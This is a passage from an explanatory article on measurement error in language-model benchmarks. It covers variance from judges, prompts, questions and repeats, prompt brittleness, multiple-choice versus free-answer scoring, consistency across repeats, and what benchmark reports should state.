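Neither more runs nor more questions will reveal an error that comes from using only one prompt or one judge. Messing uses the term "total evaluation error" for the combined uncertainty from all the choices in a test, and estimates its parts with generalisability theory. Leaving out the interactions, the variance of an average rating is roughly

V_item/N + V_prompt/P + V_judge/J + V_repeat/(N × P × J × R)

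for N items, P prompts, J judges and R repeats. Chance variation between repeats shrinks with every rating the researcher collects, whereas a judge's general leniency shrinks only with more judges.

Messing applied this to AILuminate, a safety test in which language models judge whether answers to hazardous requests are acceptable. Three judges rated 141 answers from four models. Differences between the judges, including their reactions to particular items and prompts, accounted for 73 per cent of the variance of the average. Prompt wording and repeats each accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. Messing projected that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

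Collecting more data can make an interval less trustworthy. Messing had models judge which of two chatbot answers was better and calculated 95 per cent intervals from a single judge and prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78 per cent of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's results.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that needs no judge, and its questions were the largest source of variance. Messing compared ways of using a fixed number of requests. Asking each question three times with the same prompt gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as adding new questions first, then new prompts once the questions ran out.

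Some published intervals include only the variation between runs. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on 89 command-line tasks, such intervals separated 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Messing's intervals, which allowed for the choice of tasks and for the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), overlapped for all 16 pairs. Someone who will use the leaderboard's own harness can leave out the variation between harnesses, but anyone claiming that one model is generally better at such work would need to include it.

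#### Small changes to the prompt

Messing's different wordings of the MMLU prompt explained only 2.7 per cent of the variance. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Brittlebench*, where they report that the prompt can account for up to half. They tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on original and altered versions of six multiple-choice tests. The alterations, such as typing errors, quotation marks around the prompt or paraphrasing, did not change the correct answer.

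Part of the disagreement comes from what the percentages describe. Messing reports a share of the variance of the average score, while Romanou and colleagues report a share of the variance in right and wrong answers to individual questions. If a typing error turns ten right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right, 18 answers change but the score falls by only two questions. The prompts also differed, because Messing used only clean instructions. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so their share includes ordinary variation between repeats, which is why they describe it as an upper limit.

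Scores fell substantially in some cases. For each type of change, the researchers recorded the largest drop from the original score and averaged it over the six tests. Changes to words, such as typing errors and missing spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by up to 6.5 points and GPT-5's by up to 9.3. Extra characters around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by up to 21.6 points. These are worst cases, and they partly reflect chance because the researchers chose the worst of several versions. Paraphrasing had little effect on most models, though it lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points.

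A single change to the prompt altered the order of the six models with downloadable weights in 63 per cent of cases, though this can mean as little as two adjacent models swapping places. Extra spaces and split words gave rank correlations with the original order of 0.87 to 0.91, about what two such swaps would produce among six models. Quotation marks and blank lines had a larger effect, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67. Running the original prompt a second time would have shown how often the order changes by chance.

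### Multiple choice and free answers

Replacing a test's answer options with free text can change the score by far more than its confidence interval suggests. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put one day's news questions to six models in both formats. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9 per cent with options and between 70.2 and 71.1 per cent without them, depending on which of three language models marked the answers.

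Blind guessing can't explain the whole gap. If a model knows the answer to a share c of the questions and guesses among k options on the rest, it will score

c + (1 − c)/k

With c at 0.711 and only two options, guessing would raise the score to 0.856, still below 0.869, and more options would lower it further. Unless the markers rejected many correct free answers, the models must also have recognised correct answers or ruled out wrong ones. The format changed the scores of the six models, but they ranked in the same order in both formats.

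*Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) found that three earlier models often picked the right option for questions they answered incorrectly in long form. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends having the model answer freely and using a second model to compare the reply with a reference answer. This method agreed with human marking much better than multiple choice did.

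Reading the answer from the probabilities a model assigns to the options, instead of from its written reply, can also change a score. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the probabilities gave much lower accuracy on every multiple-choice test it examined. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that the developers of a family of Arabic language models moved all their tests to written answers because reasoning models don't answer in a fixed place or form. Scores from the two methods should not appear in the same table without a warning.

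Errors in the answer key are another systematic problem. The Jais developers had three language models check the questions in 15 Arabic test sets, and removed the 5.3 per cent that all three flagged as faulty. One question gave 15 as the number of NATO members, although there are now 32. A model that always answers such a question correctly will be marked wrong in every run.

### Where repeats matter most

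Showing that a model is consistent requires asking it each question more than once, however many questions the test has. Suppose two models both score 97 per cent in a single run. The first has a 97 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, so it will get a question right four times in a row only 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). The second always answers 97 per cent of the questions correctly and always fails the rest, so it will get 97 per cent of them right four times in a row.

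*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the related variants, their scores averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4.

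Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so these figures don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. They do show that models with scores close to 100 per cent can still differ greatly in consistency. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

Consistency matters most when nobody checks the output. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance on running benchmarks, describes two AI agents with the same accuracy. One fails on a fixed set of tasks, which its users can learn to avoid or handle themselves. The other fails on different tasks each time, so its users can't plan for the failures. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models with five runs per task and found that reliability had improved only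 slightly while accuracy rose steadily.

With repeats, the researcher also has to choose how to combine them. If a model has a 70 per cent chance of solving a problem, three attempts can give four different figures:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the attempts | 70% |
| At least one success (often written pass@3) | 97% |
| A majority of successes | 78% |
| Success every time | 34% |

The second rule suits a programmer who can test several programs and keep one that works, while the last rule suits an automatic process that has to work every time.

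Repeats are also worth their cost in three other situations:

- **Small tests.** With 30 questions, each answer is worth 3.3 points. If V_w is 0.1, the standard error from chance alone is 5.8 points for one run and 2.6 for five. Repeats are the only way to improve the estimate when no more questions exist.
- **Higher temperatures.** A model that is nearly certain at a temperature of 0.3 may vary considerably at 1, so a pilot at one setting is a poor guide to another.
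- **Rare failures.** If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 replies, whatever the question, a single run of 200 questions has only an 18 per cent chance of showing it. If only one kind of request triggers the failure and the test contains none, repeats will never reveal it.

### What a benchmark report should state

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends several trials per question, a measure of uncertainty and a record of the settings. It also advises evaluators to choose prompts and settings using different questions from those that produce the final score, because otherwise the prompt may suit those questions by chance.

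Choosing the best of several runs has a similar effect. In Miller's 100-question example, the best of five runs would score on average about 4.7 points above the model's real accuracy on those questions. Messing considers a developer who enters 27 equally good versions of a model in a chatbot ranking and publishes only the best result. The estimated gain is 56 Elo points with one judge and one prompt, and 32 when averaging over three judges and five prompts.

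A report that lets readers judge a score should therefore give:

- whether the score describes these questions or similar ones
- the number of questions, the number of groups of related questions and the number of runs, including runs that the researchers left out
- the result of every question in every run, or at least V_b and V_w
- a 95 per cent interval and how the researchers calculated it, treating the question or group of questions as the unit
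- for a comparison of models, the paired difference and its interval
- the full prompt, the answer format and the method of reading or marking the answers, with the judge's agreement with people if a model did the marking
- the rule for combining repeated attempts
- the exact model, provider, date, temperature, reasoning setting and length limit
- the number of refusals, unreadable replies and replies that the length limit cut off, and how the researchers scored them
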